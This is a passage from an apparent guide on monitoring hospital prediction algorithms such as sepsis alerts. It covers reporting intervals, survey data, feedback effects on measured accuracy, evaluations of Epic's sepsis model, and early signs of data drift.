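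| UC Davis | Strategic fit, safety, accuracy, fairness, evidence | None stated | Approves, declines and withdraws models |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Use by staff, workflow, accuracy, disagreements between software and radiologists | Each department decides, according to risk and workload | Advisory; departments act on the findings |

*DEPLOYR*, published by Stanford Health Care, describes software that runs models inside the patient record and tracks their performance over time. The researchers tested it with 12 models that predict laboratory results, and did not show doctors the predictions. Software like this can save an analyst days of work, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the results.

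### How often to report

None of the four schemes sets a single interval for all algorithms. The interval should depend first on how much harm the algorithm could do before the next report. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests regular review for software that looks for urgent problems, such as a collapsed lung, and lighter checks for lower-risk uses. In its example, the disagreement rate between the software and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a closer look. A department that audits monthly would notice this within a couple of months, while one that audits yearly could take two years. The college also suggests watching quick measures between audits, such as how often the software flags a scan.

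The number of patients matters too. A hospital with a tenth of the example hospital's admissions would expect 100 alerts a quarter, 35 of them correct. Six fewer correct alerts would take its PPV below 30%, compared with 51 fewer at the larger hospital. The small hospital could pool its results over a year, but then it might react too slowly. If the PPV fell to 20% after three quarters at 35%, the yearly figure would still be 31%. Reporting both the latest quarter and the past year is better.

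Some outcomes take so long to appear that a report cannot assess a recent period. A quarterly report on sepsis can allow a few weeks for doctors to settle the diagnoses. A report on one-year survival after a transplant has to use patients who had surgery at least a year earlier. It should pair those results with recent figures on who is receiving organ offers, or the committee will learn only about last year's problems. NHS Blood and Transplant reports every six months on the UK's liver allocation score. A report on an algorithm that drafts notes can include samples that clinicians rate as soon as they have read them.

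Events such as a new software version, a change in the laboratory, or a crossed limit call for an extra report, regardless of the timetable.

### What hospitals say they do

The most detailed recent figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital IT. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2024 survey, which received 2,253 responses from American hospitals, a response rate of 51%. The 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models were asked what share of those models had been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system".

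| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first column makes local checking look almost universal, but it could include a hospital that had evaluated only one of its 30 models. For 2023, Chang and colleagues' figure falls from 80% for at least a few models to 63% for all or most. A study of that year's survey, covered by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them locally for accuracy.

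Only about 3% to 5% of respondents said that their hospital had evaluated none of its models, but far more didn't know. The respondent was typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the hospital's algorithms, the results are not reaching everyone who should see them. We also can't tell from a "yes" how often staff checked the models or whether anyone acted on what they found.

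It is harder to tell how many committees remain responsible after launch. The survey asked who was "accountable for evaluating models" without distinguishing between evaluation before and after launch, and it let hospitals choose several answers. Sixty-six percent named a committee or task force for predictive models, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. A quarter named four different bodies, which makes it easy for each to assume that another is monitoring the models. According to the newsletter AI Health Pulse, the American Hospital Association found that fewer than one in five AI committees have duties such as monitoring after launch. The 2024 survey did not ask about this, and the figure remains unconfirmed.

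Other surveys suggest that governance lags behind use, although they measure it more loosely. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (2025) covers a survey of 233 health systems, of which 88% used AI but only 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) also reports significant gaps in validation and measuring success, but its survey included only just over two dozen health system leaders.

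### Do dashboards lead to decisions?

A hospital can spend a lot of time on these reports without changing anything. If reading one patient's notes takes ten minutes, checking all 1,100 patients flagged in the specimen quarter would take 183 hours, or about five weeks' work for one person. A hospital with 50 similar algorithms would need nearly 20 people working full-time on these checks. Digital Health Insights describes health leaders who found that the business case for their tools had never included the costs of training, governance and compliance.

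Reviewing only a sample of flagged patients reduces the work but makes the PPV less precise. Reading the notes of 200 patients would take about 33 hours. Software can produce the counts that need no clinical judgement. The committee can also remove any figure that would not change a decision. Members who can't say what they would do if a figure doubled probably don't need it every quarter.

The evidence that reports lead to decisions is encouraging but thin. Liao and colleagues argue that monitoring at Wisconsin has worked because it led the health system to replace some algorithms with better versions and retire others. One retired algorithm predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the prediction. Retiring the algorithm was sensible, but it was still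 working properly, so we can't tell from this example whether the committee would have caught one that had begun to harm patients.

A report also achieves little if the committee cannot enforce its decisions. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute, recommends that AI governance bodies have open communication with senior leaders and that those leaders take their recommendations seriously. Under the online handbook, the committee can shut down an underperforming algorithm without the agreement of the department that requested it.

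### What small hospitals can do

Small hospitals have less money for this work. Advisory Board (2025) cites a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, in which small hospitals set aside a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. Independent hospitals also check their models less. In a breakdown by Chang and colleagues that appears to count hospitals checking all or most of their models, 41% of independent hospitals evaluated accuracy and 38% monitored models after launch, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals in a larger system.

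A small hospital can start by listing its algorithms and naming an owner for each. It may not need a new committee. Bryan Health, an American health system, has built AI review into its existing IT procedures, and five groups each have a 12-question assessment for proposed tools. When Joyce and colleagues described the arrangement, Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch, so a hospital can have an efficient approval process and still leave monitoring undone.

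The Royal College of Radiologists considers a small manual audit an adequate substitute for hospitals without specialised software. In the simplest version, staff review every scan that the software marked as positive over a set period and calculate the PPV. This audit doesn't cover the cases the software missed. A hospital using a sepsis alert can fill much of this gap by also checking whether the alert flagged each patient who left with a diagnosis of sepsis. A hospital with a tenth of the example hospital's admissions would have about 100 flagged patients and 50 with sepsis each quarter. Since 35 would be in both groups, staff would need to read 115 sets of notes, which would take about 19 hours.

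Hospitals can also pool their results. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools and sends each participating organisation its own results. The pooled data can reveal trends sooner than a single hospital could find them. Vendors can supply figures on processing times and failures, but the hospital still has to check accuracy on its own patients. A hospital that can't spare 19 hours a quarter to check a sepsis alert should reconsider whether it can run one safely.

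## Measuring whether the algorithm still helps patients

A small hospital that reads 115 sets of notes each quarter will know how often its sepsis alert was right, but it can't tell from the diagnoses whether staff acted on the alerts or whether patients did better because of them. Accuracy, use by staff and benefit to patients each need their own measure, and IHI, the institute behind the heart-failure example, treats them as separate things to monitor.

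| Question | Measure for the example alert | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Are the predictions accurate? | PPV and sensitivity among patients whose treatment the alert did not change | The baseline |
| Do staff act on them? | Share of alerts after which a clinician examines the patient within an hour | A target the committee sets before launch |
| Do patients fare better? | Deaths in hospital per 1,000 admissions | Similar patients whose doctors had no alert |

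An algorithm can change what staff do without helping patients. Sandhu and colleagues describe a sepsis algorithm at Duke that sends its output to specially trained nurses, who phone the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. Compliance with SEP-1, the standard behind American hospitals' quality reports on sepsis care, rose from 31% in 2017 and most of 2018 to 64% between late 2018 and early 2020. These figures don't include how many patients survived. They are also preliminary before-and-after figures, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the rise.

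The table measures deaths against all admissions because an alert that prevents sepsis can raise the death rate among sepsis patients even when fewer people die. Suppose 50 of the example hospital's 500 sepsis patients used to die each quarter, or 10%. The alert then prevents 140 cases, most of them mild, and five of the deaths. The hospital now records 45 deaths among 360 sepsis patients, or 12.5%.

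### Effective treatment can make an alert look inaccurate

Suppose the hospital measured the example alert's baseline before staff could see the alerts. Once staff can see them, doctors start treatment early, and 140 of the 350 correctly flagged patients never develop the organ damage that the recorded definition of sepsis requires. The analyst counts those 140 as false alerts. The measured PPV falls from 35% to 21% (210 out of 1,000), and the measured sensitivity from 70% to 58% (210 out of 360).

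Both figures are now low enough to trigger an investigation under the committee's limits. If treatment had prevented 11 more cases, the PPV would have dropped below 20% and the committee would have had to suspend an alert that was working well.

A PPV of 21% could also mean that the algorithm has got worse, or that sepsis has become less common. The other counts in the report help distinguish these explanations.

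| | Treatment prevents 140 cases | The algorithm gets worse | Sepsis becomes half as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 842 |
| Recorded sepsis cases | 360 | 500 | 250 |
| PPV | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 58% | 42% | 70% |
| Missed cases | 150 | 290 | 75 |

Missed cases are the most useful clue because treatment prompted by an alert cannot change their number: patients without an alert get the same care as before. In practice, several causes may affect the counts in the same quarter, so they are only a guide to where to look first.

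Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how successful treatment affects the measured performance of a published hospital algorithm. They assumed that some flagged patients received treatment they would not otherwise have had, and that it prevented the predicted harm in some of them. As both proportions rose towards 100%, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the algorithm's scores had not changed. A value below 0.5 means that patients with high scores were less likely to come to harm than patients with low ones. No real treatment works that well, but the error in this measure grows as care improves.

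The same paper shows that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition, is unaffected if the algorithm influences care only through its alerts. For the example alert, it stays at 98.3%. But *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which clinicians see a predicted risk of hospital readmission for every patient, and the measured negative predictive value is too high. A hospital that displays scores as well as alerts therefore can't assume that its count of missed cases is unaffected by the algorithm's influence on care.

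Retraining an algorithm on records from after its launch can turn the measurement error into an error in the algorithm itself. Those records include patients who looked very ill but survived because an alert led to treatment, so the retrained algorithm may learn that their symptoms are harmless, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which an algorithm that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Using one algorithm can also make another less accurate if the second is trained later. When the researchers built a new model for predicting death after a kidney-injury algorithm had been in use, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

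In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the simulation's lead author recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions have affected. For the example alert, this would mean recording when a clinician saw each alert and what they did next. Without that record, an analyst can't tell treated patients from false alarms.

### Harmful predictions can look accurate

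A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare patients needless side effects, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to those an algorithm predicts will live longest. The algorithm correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

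To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months. When the second group no longer receives it, only 20 of them survive that long, while the first group does as well as before. Twenty more patients die, but the reported area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

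A rising area under the curve can therefore mean that the algorithm is helping patients or harming them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which it is for a simple case where the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital treats with the algorithm | Whom it treated before | If the area rises | If the area falls |
|---|---|---|---|
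| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so a committee can't just look up its algorithm in the table. But it needs to know which patients were getting the treatment before launch, and accuracy reports seldom include that.

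Good calibration can also be misleading. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that an algorithm that is well calibrated before and after launch has changed nothing. If 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fell ill before launch, and 20% still do, nobody has reduced their risk. If an alert meant to prevent illness stays just as well calibrated after launch, the committee should ask whether staff are acting on it.

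Sepsis alerts can also appear more accurate than they are because of how hospitals define sepsis. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, combines organ damage with a suspected infection, which analysts recognise from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders. If 100 of the example's 650 falsely flagged patients met the definition only because the alert had prompted tests and antibiotics, the measured PPV would rise from 35% to 45%. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured accuracy of the second Epic algorithm in their 2026 study. This is less of a concern because sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the switch, and all four had already been using alerts from the first version.

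### Finding out what would have happened without the alert

In each of these examples, the hospital cannot observe how a patient would have fared if the algorithm had produced no output. It can estimate this in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

The simplest method is to run the algorithm silently before launch, storing its outputs without showing them to staff. This gives a baseline that isn't distorted by treatment the algorithm prompted, and it reveals faults that tests on past records miss. In the five-week silent test of Stanford's *DEPLOYR* software, all 12 models ranked patients less well than they had on past records, with the area under the curve falling by 0.01 to 0.08. One possible reason is that past records include information that isn't available when the model has to make its prediction. The *DEPLOYR* paper recommends basing the decision to launch on the silent results.

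During a silent quarter, the example hospital would lose the chance to prevent 140 cases with the alert, although nobody would yet know whether the alert could prevent any. The baseline also becomes outdated as patients and software change. A hospital that already depends on an alert may be unwilling to turn it off for a test, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic versions silently side by side.

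After launch, the hospital can withhold a random share of alerts. If it withheld one in ten, about 100 patients a quarter would trigger an alert that nobody saw. Around 35 of them would develop sepsis, compared with 21 in every 100 patients whose alerts staff did see. This experiment would measure both the algorithm's undistorted PPV (35%) and the alert's benefit (14 percentage points). But about 14 patients a quarter would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. With only 100 patients, the measured PPV could also easily fall anywhere from 26% to 44% by chance.

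Ansari and colleagues object that withholding an alert becomes harder to justify once staff routinely rely on it. This objection is strong when the alert has proven benefits, but much weaker when nobody knows whether it helps, since an ineffective alert wastes staff time and leads to unnecessary antibiotics. A short trial with a fixed end date seems easier to defend than withholding alerts indefinitely.

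A hospital can avoid withholding individual alerts by introducing the algorithm on a few wards at a time, in random order. Wards still waiting for it provide the comparison, and every ward gets it in the end. The hospital needs enough wards to compare and must allow for seasonal differences, because more wards will have the alert in later months. Doctors who move between wards may also bring new habits to wards that are still waiting. The comparison ends once the last ward has joined, so this method can measure the benefit at launch but not whether it lasts.

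Hospitals can evaluate an alert with a fixed threshold without withholding it from patients who reach the threshold. If an alert goes off at a score of 50, patients whose highest score was 49 are much like those who reached 50, except that nobody received an alert about them. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. *DEPLOYR* recommends this approach, called regression discontinuity, for algorithms that display a result only above a certain risk. It measures the benefit only for patients near the threshold, who may gain less than the sickest, and it needs many of them. It also fails if staff can see the scores and worry about a 49 as much as a 50.

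Clinicians can also read the notes of a random sample of patients, including some whom the algorithm did not flag. They may recognise an infection that doctors treated before it damaged any organs, which a search of diagnosis codes would miss. Reviewers should not know which patients triggered an alert, because that could influence their judgement. The main drawback is the time this takes. In the example, only 150 of the 9,000 unflagged patients have sepsis, so a random sample of 200 unflagged patients would include only three or four cases. The hospital can find more by oversampling unflagged patients who received antibiotics, if the analyst corrects for the oversampling when calculating sensitivity.

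A calculation may help where no experiment is possible. For a case like the example, the PPV formula from Ansari and colleagues comes down to this:

True PPV = measured PPV + (cases prevented ÷ patients flagged)

With 140 cases prevented among 1,000 flagged patients, the corrected PPV is 21% + 14%, or 35%. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. The number of prevented cases is hard to determine because nobody can count cases that did not happen. The hospital has to estimate how many more patients received early treatment after launch and how often the treatment works. If 350 more patients a quarter received it and it prevented sepsis in 40% of them, the answer would be 140. If an analyst mistakenly put the effect at 20%, the estimate would fall to 70 prevented cases and the PPV to 28%, and the committee would investigate a fault that didn't exist.

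Estimating the treatment's effect means comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there may be no one to compare them with. Patients whose alerts a doctor dismissed make a poor comparison group, because the doctor probably thought they looked well. The formula also assumes one prediction per patient, but many sepsis alert systems recalculate the score every few minutes.

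Most hospitals will learn the most for the effort from a silent period before launch and a regular count of missed cases. Withholding alerts makes most sense when the committee seriously doubts that an alert helps and is prepared to retire it if it doesn't.

### What evaluations of the Epic sepsis algorithm found

The best-known independent check of a sepsis alert, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), tested the first version of Epic's algorithm on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them involved sepsis.

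The area under the curve was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. At the threshold the hospital used, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. These rates imply that it flagged roughly 7,000 hospital stays, about 840 of them correctly, and missed some 1,700 cases of sepsis.

Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings could come only after a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of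 Sepsis* cites outside studies in which the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the old version's PPV was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity of 60%, roughly half the new version's. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Depending on the site, its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The 2021 results are a poor guide to the version many hospitals now use, although more than 100 organisations were still running the original in August 2025.

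The new figures leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model silently, so that treatment prompted by its scores could not affect the results. For more than five months in 2024, nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system stored each patient's scores without showing them to clinicians. The study covered 198,494 hospital visits and applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

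| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of definition alone changed the area under the curve by as much as 0.09. When the researchers repeated the Sepsis-3 analysis using only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate order often means that the doctor already suspects sepsis. Leaving out scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop. Much of the algorithm's apparent performance may therefore come from patients whom doctors were already investigating, who benefit less from an alert.

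Neither 2026 study shows whether the algorithm saves lives. No clinician at Mass General Brigham saw the scores, so the scores could not have changed anyone's care. About a tenth of the sepsis patients in the four-system study died in hospital, but Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure the alert's effect on deaths, and they call for research that does. A single hospital would struggle to answer the question from its own records. If the example hospital's sepsis deaths fell from 50 to 45 a quarter, five fewer deaths would matter a great deal, but the drop would be smaller than the usual variation between quarters.

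## Early signs in the data and in the algorithm's outputs

Confirmed diagnoses come too late to catch a fault quickly. In the specimen report, the laboratory replaced its lactate analyser on 4 May, and someone checked the units that day. If nobody had checked and the algorithm had begun to misread the results, the first PPV to reflect the fault would have appeared in the report signed on 28 July. By then about 460 more patients with sepsis would have passed through the hospital. Checking the lactate values reaching the algorithm could have exposed the mistake the next morning. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, finds that methods that need confirmed outcomes suit scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring.

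Six early signs can be detected without a diagnosis. The table lists them in the order data flow through the algorithm, ending with changes to the software.

| Sign | What the hospital logs | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Share of patients lacking each input; age of the latest result | Doctors order fewer tests for patients who are less ill | Whether results reached the record but not the algorithm |
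| Changed units or codes | Median and range of each input; entries the software can't match | A more precise analyser | Twenty patients' laboratory results against the values the algorithm received |
| Different mix of patients | Age, ward and route of admission | Flu season, a merger, a closed ward | Alert rate and accuracy within each group |
| Shifted spread of scores | Share of patients in each score band | Sicker patients | Which inputs moved, and on which wards |
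| Changed alert rate | Patients scored and patients flagged, each week | Cancelled operations | Notes of a sample of flagged patients |
| Software update | Version and threshold beside every score | A repair that ought to change the scores | Old and new versions on the same patients |

Most of these checks depend on what the hospital stored at the time. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every run of an algorithm. It holds the software version, the patient, the inputs, the output and, where possible, what happened to the patient afterwards. The software opens the record when the run starts, so the log includes failed runs.

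### Missing and late inputs

One of MedLog's trials was at the University Hospital of Bern, where an algorithm called BEACON warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may fail. Over 114 days, the log collected 223,840 records on 212 patients. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, but staff at the bedside saw only the reassuring score. The risk also fell in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, so less frequent testing of stable patients doesn't seem to explain the drop.

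A high rate of failed runs can be harmless. At the Montreal Heart Institute, algorithms that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries failed on 92 of 607 runs (15%) in June and July 2026. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) traces all 92 failures to studies that lacked the type of images the algorithms needed. The software correctly rejected these studies and logged the reason each time. A hospital that counted failures without recording the reasons could not have distinguished these rejections from failures caused by a broken connection.

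Fewer missing values can also be a warning. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to predictions than the result. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so if the example hospital added lactate to the standard blood tests for every admission, the algorithm might start to treat healthy patients as suspected cases.

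### Changed units and codes

A lactate of 4 millimoles per litre equals 36 milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory switched from milligrams to millimoles and nobody adjusted the algorithm, the median value it received would drop overnight to a ninth of its previous level, a change that is easy to spot.

Changes in what the data mean are harder to find because the numbers still look plausible. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of 18 million adults, which found that one in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common when American hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. They also describe an algorithm that predicted deaths in intensive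 care and suddenly lost accuracy when new software began recording the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored its performance by changing how they prepared the data.

Coding changes can distort the recorded outcome as well as the inputs. After new sepsis codes and payment categories came into force in the United States, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate fell. If a hospital had used those codes to judge a sepsis alert, the alert's positive predictive value (PPV) would have risen even if the alert had not improved.

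### A different mix of patients

Suppose 4,000 of the example hospital's 10,000 admissions are planned and 6,000 are emergencies. The alert flags 160 of the planned patients (4%) and 840 of the emergencies (14%), which gives the usual 1,000. If the hospital cancels all planned admissions for a quarter, the alert rate rises from 10% to 14%, although the algorithm flags the same share of emergencies as before.

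An analyst can allow for this by applying the baseline rates to the new mix of patients. Here the expected alert rate is 14%. If the observed rate is also about 14%, the change in patients explains the rise. If it is 20%, the committee needs another explanation.

### A shifted spread of scores

Analysts often reduce a change in the spread of scores to one number, the population stability index. They sort patients into score bands and add up one term for each band:

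Index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of patients in the band (taken from the baseline), a is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no band's share has changed.

| Score band | Baseline (e) | Now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| High | 10% | 18% | 0.047 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.064 |

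The index is about 0.06, and by convention a value below 0.1 counts as no important change, even though the share of high scores has risen by 80%. If the example alert flags everyone in the high band, nurses now get 138 alerts a week instead of 77.

The index can also raise an alarm over a change that nobody on the wards would notice. If the three bands moved from 70/20/10% to 50/40/10%, the index would be 0.21, twice the customary limit, with no extra alerts. The formula doesn't account for which band triggers an alert or for the direction of the change. Swapping a and e gives the same result, so a fall in high scores from 18% to 10% would add the same 0.047 as the rise.

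The alert rate needs its own line and limit in the report. The specimen report shows the rate beside its baseline but sets no limit. The committee could add one, for instance by investigating any week when the rate is below 7% or above 13%, and control charts can show whether that range allows enough for chance. The veterans' score always flags the top tenth of patients, so its alert rate can't change. For that score, the committee would have to track the minimum score for the top tenth.

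### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

The best-documented change in an alert rate came with the first wave of covid-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis algorithm in four health systems. It uses a threshold of 6 out of 100 and allows at most one alert per patient per day. Week 0 in the table begins with the first covid-19 case.

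| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. In week 1, the number of alerts was still slightly below normal, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later.

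Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients unlikely to trigger an alert, but this explains only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%, not 21%. Cancellations can't increase the number of alerts, so either the patients who remained or arrived were sicker, or the algorithm was raising more false alarms.

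The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first covid-19 patient. Nurses gave the first warning. They reported a volume of alerts that "felt untenable", as the governance committee's head put it in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter he co-wrote, attributes the shutdown to "spurious alerting" that arose because covid-19 had changed how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis.

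The counts don't prove that explanation, because Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the 2020 alerts were correct. There was a case for a pause either way, because staff had more alerts than they could handle, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with a virus.

### Software updates

An update can improve an algorithm on average and still make it less safe for people who are used to the old version. Suppose version 4.2 of the example alert still flags 1,000 patients a quarter but finds 400 of the 500 with sepsis instead of 350. Its PPV rises to 40% and its sensitivity to 80%. It finds 90 patients the old version missed but misses 40 the old version found. If most of those 40 are on the surgical wards, nurses there may be worse off, because they have learned over several years that a patient without an alert rarely has sepsis,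 and nobody has told them that this may have changed on their wards.

The title of *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) refers to cases in which users can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. The paper's argument is philosophical and does not rest on a documented accident. Ferrario and Hatherley reject three simple policies. Telling clinicians about every change would make the important ones easy to miss, telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated experience, and stopping updates would leave the algorithm out of date as its patients change. They propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose and to whom. For the example alert, surgical nurses might get two sentences before the switch, while the committee gets the full comparison.

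Regulation only partly covers this problem. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if a change was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An update that doesn't require a new assessment can still change what a nurse should conclude when no alert appears.

An analyst can find the 40 patients by running the new version on the previous quarter's stored inputs and comparing its alerts with the old ones in the log. The comparison should list disagreements in both directions, by ward and patient group, because the overall figures don't show them. Staff in the Royal College of Radiologists' lung-nodule case found the differences between versions this way.

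The hospital also needs a change log, with a dated entry for each new software version, threshold, laboratory method, coding system and standard set of tests. Each entry should name the person who checked how the change affects the algorithm. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that IT departments flag any change upstream of a predictive algorithm and that clinicians report changes IT may miss, such as a new template for notes. Someone also has to check the records. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the algorithms on their platform, one information file named the wrong type of scan and several algorithms lacked files they needed to run. None of these had reached clinicians.

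### Comparing several models on one scan

A hospital can also get a warning about a single output before anyone knows the diagnosis. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Stanford for algorithms that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The researchers built five other models in different ways and trained them for the same task. These models read each scan alongside the hospital's main algorithm, and the monitor calculates what percentage of them agree with it. If agreement is low, the radiologist looks more closely or asks for a second opinion. The method needs only the main algorithm's answer, so it works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

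Fang and colleagues tested a system that warns when confidence in a bleed-detection algorithm's result is low, using nearly 3,000 scans. When the algorithm reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

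For example, suppose the main algorithm reports 1,000 scans as clear, and the monitor flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If 100 of the scans contain a missed bleed, radiologists recheck 105 scans and find 60 bleeds. If only ten scans contain one, radiologists recheck about 56 scans and find six bleeds.

Agreement does not prove that an answer is correct. The monitor tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that resembled bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult, and its performance differed by sex, age and race. Training it requires scans with known diagnoses, and each task requires a new set of models. A hospital that can meet these requirements could report to its committee the weekly share of scans with low agreement as another early sign.

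### Drift without harm and harm without drift

All these signs can indicate drift, a change over time in the patients, the data or the link between data and outcome that can worsen an algorithm's performance. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In the table, x stands for a patient's inputs, y for the outcome, and p(y given x) for the risk of the outcome for a patient with those inputs.

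| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The risk for given inputs, p(y given x) | More patients over 85 arrive |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, p(y) | How patients with and without it look, p(x given y) | Sepsis cases halve |
| Concept drift | The risk for given inputs, p(y given x) | The mix of inputs, p(x) | A virus now causes many of the same fevers |

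Data can drift without making an algorithm worse at finding the patients it is meant to find. The veterans' score, for instance, kept roughly the same sensitivity while admissions and deaths became rarer. Suspending an algorithm whenever the data drifted would deprive patients of working tools, so committees should usually investigate an early sign before suspending the algorithm.

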